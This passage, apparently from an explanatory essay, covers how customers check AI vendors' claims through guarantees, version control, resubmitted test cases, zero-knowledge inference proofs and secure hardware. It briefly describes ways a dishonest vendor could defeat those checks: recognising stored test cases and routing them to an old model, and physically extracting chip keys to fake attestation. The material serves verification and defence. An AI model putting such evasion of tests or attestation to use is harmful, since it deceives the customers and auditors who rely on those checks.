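| 90% | about 1% | $39,000 |
| 85% | about 45% | −$5,000 |
| 80% | about 96% | −$56,000 |

Only a vendor whose tool is right more than about 85% of the time can expect to profit from this offer, so making it is evidence that the vendor believes its tool is that accurate. A vendor that overestimates its tool's accuracy because of poor testing will make the same offer in good faith.

A vendor can guarantee its tool's accuracy even if it has too little money to honor the guarantee. For example, a start-up that collects $5 million from 50 customers for an inaccurate tool and spends $3 million has only $2 million left to meet claims of nearly $5 million. To protect themselves, customers can pay the fee into an account that releases it only after the tool's accuracy has been checked. Alternatively, an insurer can back the guarantee. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold cover for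 the performance of AI systems since 2018. An insurer has to examine a system before pricing the risk, so it becomes a confidential reviewer with its own money at stake.

Most disputes will be about what counts as a failure. If Epic had guaranteed Mass General Brigham an AUROC of 0.88 for its second sepsis model, it would have owed a refund under one of the three definitions of sepsis but not the other two. When Britain's health service agreed in 2007 to pay for the cancer drug bortezomib only if patients responded, the two sides tied the refund to a blood protein that laboratories could measure, but few decision-support systems have such a convenient measure of success.

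Users can also affect the outcome. When nurses act on a correct alert and prevent a crisis, the alert looks like a false alarm. A vendor that refunds money for each false alarm would also pay for these correct alerts, and so would have a financial incentive to avoid hospitals with good nurses.

Paying for success creates the opposite temptation. In 2023 the software company Intercom began charging $0.99 for each customer query that its chatbot resolved. It counted a query as resolved if the customer confirmed it or left without asking for more help, so the count included some people who had given up.

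If a vendor is paid for improvement, the contract needs a baseline. Suppose a retailer uses a vendor's pricing software in shops with €10 million in sales and agrees to pay the vendor 10% of any gain. Sales in those shops rise by 8% in a warm spring, but sales also rise by 5% in shops that don't use the software. The vendor will ask for €80,000, based on the full rise, and the retailer will offer €30,000, based on the difference. They can avoid this argument by choosing the comparison shops at random before they start.

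### Fixed versions and undeclared changes

Trials, reviews and refunds apply to the version that someone checked. A contract can require the vendor to put a version number on every output, give notice of changes and let the customer keep the old version until it has tested the new one. The vendor should explain in the notice how scores will change. For example, scores of 300 or more became far more common under the new Overdose Risk Score, and clinicians needed to know that more than they needed to know the new weights.

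A vendor that freezes a model has to maintain several versions and cannot correct the frozen ones for drift. The FDA lets makers of medical devices agree with it in advance on a plan that states which changes they will make and how they will test them, so they do not have to seek permission each time.

Customers who run the model on their own machines can check that its file has not changed. If the vendor hosts the model, customers can save old cases with their answers, resubmit the cases later, and compare the results. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, a single different answer reveals a change. If an update alters a fraction *c* of answers, *n* stored cases will reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ. With 200 cases, the customer has a 98% chance of detecting an update that alters 2% of answers, but only an 18% chance if it alters 0.1%.

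Language models often choose words partly at random, so two different replies don't prove that the models behind them differ. The customer has to collect many replies and compare their distributions. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin (2024) did this for 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and found that the replies from 11 of them were distributed differently from those produced by Meta's published weights. Some differences may have come from compressing the model to save money, and the test does not show which version is better.

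Vendors can also change what goes into the model without changing the model itself. A hidden instruction added to every question could alter a recommendation as much as new weights would. A blog post by Grace Kind distinguishes the integrity of the model from that of the input, the settings and the output.

A dishonest vendor might recognise the stored cases and send them to the old version. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Customers can make the stored cases harder to recognise by mixing them into ordinary work.

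Another method checks the calculation as well as the answer. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records small fingerprints of the numbers inside a language model as it produces a reply. A checker repeats the calculation, using a fraction of the original computation, and compares the fingerprints to detect a changed model or prompt. The checker needs the model's weights, so if the model is secret, the checker must be someone the vendor trusts.

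### Proving which model ran

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the secret information that makes it true. A vendor can use one to prove that a particular reply came from a particular model without showing the checker the model's weights. Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype for language models, on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model.

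The process has four steps:

1. The provider computes a short fingerprint of the weights, called a commitment, and publishes it. Nobody can feasibly recover the weights from it or find different weights that match it.
2. The customer sends a question and receives a reply.
3. The provider expresses the model's calculation as equations that link the committed weights, the question and the reply. It then builds a proof that the equations hold.
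4. The customer's computer checks the proof against the commitment, the question and the reply. If the provider used other weights, the check fails.

The customer can check the proof without repeating the whole calculation because a few random tests are enough to expose a false result. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a provider multiplies

W = (2 1; 0 3) by X = (1 4; 2 1),

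where semicolons separate the rows. The right answer is (4 9; 6 3), but the provider claims (4 9; 6 5). A checker picks two random numbers, say 3 and 7. Multiplying X by them gives (31, 13), and multiplying W by that gives (75, 39). The claimed answer multiplied by 3 and 7 gives (75, 53), so the claim is false. This false answer would pass only if the second random number were zero. For tables with *n* rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about *n*³ steps and the test about 3*n*².

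In this example the checker sees W. A zero-knowledge system also uses random tests, but the provider answers them with masked values tied to the commitment, so the checker learns whether the equations hold and nothing else about the weights. The provider must not know the random numbers in advance. Systems like FlashProve derive them from a hash, a scrambled digest of what the provider has already committed to, so a provider who alters a false answer to pass the test also changes the test.

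Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the costs.

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 graphics processor |
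| Storing or sending a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |
| Extra computing | About 72 times the graphics-processor time of ordinary use, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

These figures are a large improvement. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running a model normally. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model, according to Anthropic, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The company Attestable reports 53 tokens a second on one H100 for Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion weights, but outsiders could not rerun Attestable's benchmarks as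 of 12 August, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

Whether a 72-fold cost is too much depends on the decision. If an ordinary recommendation costs a tenth of a cent to compute, a proof adds about seven cents, which is negligible for a mortgage decision but too much for a free chatbot. The provider can also prove only a sample of its replies. FlashProve produces proofs in batches after the replies (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*), so a customer could wait until it has every reply before choosing which to check. If it checks 100 of 10,000, the provider's computing bill rises by about 72% instead of 7,200%, and the customer has a 99.4% chance of catching a provider that secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of the replies.

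For now, the prototype is too limited for most commercial uses. It handles at most 1,024 tokens and requires a model that activates only part of its network for each token. It hides the model's weights but not its design. According to Infobae, Anthropic has warned that the time it takes to produce a proof could leak information about the weights.

FlashProve also proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the highest-scoring token. Ordinary services use less exact arithmetic. Researchers scored 192 replies from such a service, and none matched the whole-number version at every token, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. A provider would have to serve the provable version or accept a looser check that leaves more room to substitute another model.

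Many decision-support models are far smaller than a language model, so proofs about them take less computation. Jiaheng Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved a model's accuracy on a whole test set without revealing the model. The proof took 250 seconds to produce for a decision tree with 1,029 nodes, tested on 5,000 cases. A vendor could use such a proof to back an advertised accuracy figure, provided someone else chose the test cases after the vendor had committed to the model.

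A proof of identity becomes useful when the commitment also appears in a test report. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a workshop on verifying AI, describes this use, in which an auditor or user confirms that the running model is the one that third parties evaluated. Without the report, the customer knows only that the vendor is using the same unknown model every day. Hospitals train Epic's second sepsis model on their own data, so each hospital's model has its own weights and would need its own commitment and test.

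A proof establishes only that the provider did the promised calculation on the given input. It cannot show whether a nurse typed the right temperature or whether a lender's records mixed up two borrowers. For Michigan's doctors, a proof would have confirmed that every alert from the first sepsis model came from the model Epic had committed to, but that model would still have missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

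### Secure hardware

Secure processors offer similar assurance at much lower cost. Each one contains a secret key from its manufacturer. When the processor loads a program and a model, it computes a fingerprint of both and signs it with the key. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the fingerprint with the one in the test report. The processor also encrypts the model's weights in memory so that other software on the machine can't read them.

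A secure processor can run a model with ordinary arithmetic and long inputs. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the secure mode of Nvidia's H100 processor slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. But the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the machine's owner. Nvidia's guarantees for the H100 do not cover sophisticated physical attacks, as noze points out. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing under $1,000 to extract signing keys from secure Intel and AMD processors, and then fake evidence that Nvidia's chips were running securely.

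Secure hardware is more convincing in a third party's data centre or on the customer's premises than on the vendor's own machines, because there the vendor has physical access to the hardware that is meant to keep it in check. If the hardware is on the customer's premises, though, the vendor has to worry that the customer will attack the chip to get the weights.

A customer can choose between these arrangements according to what it most doubts.

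| Customer's doubt | Arrangement that addresses it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool work on our cases? | Local trial, with inputs, target and earlier results disclosed | Too few cases, or a vendor that has already seen them |
| Is something wrong inside it that our cases would not reveal? | Confidential review | The vendor picks the reviewer or blocks publication |
| Does the vendor believe its own figures? | Refund or payment by results | The vendor is mistaken or bankrupt, or disputes the outcome |
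| Has the tool changed since we tested it? | Fixed versions, notice and resubmitted cases | Small changes, or a vendor that recognises the test |
| Did this output come from the model that someone tested? | Zero-knowledge proof | High cost for large models, and wrong inputs |
| Can we confirm the model's identity cheaply for every output? | Secure hardware | A physical attack by whoever holds the machine |
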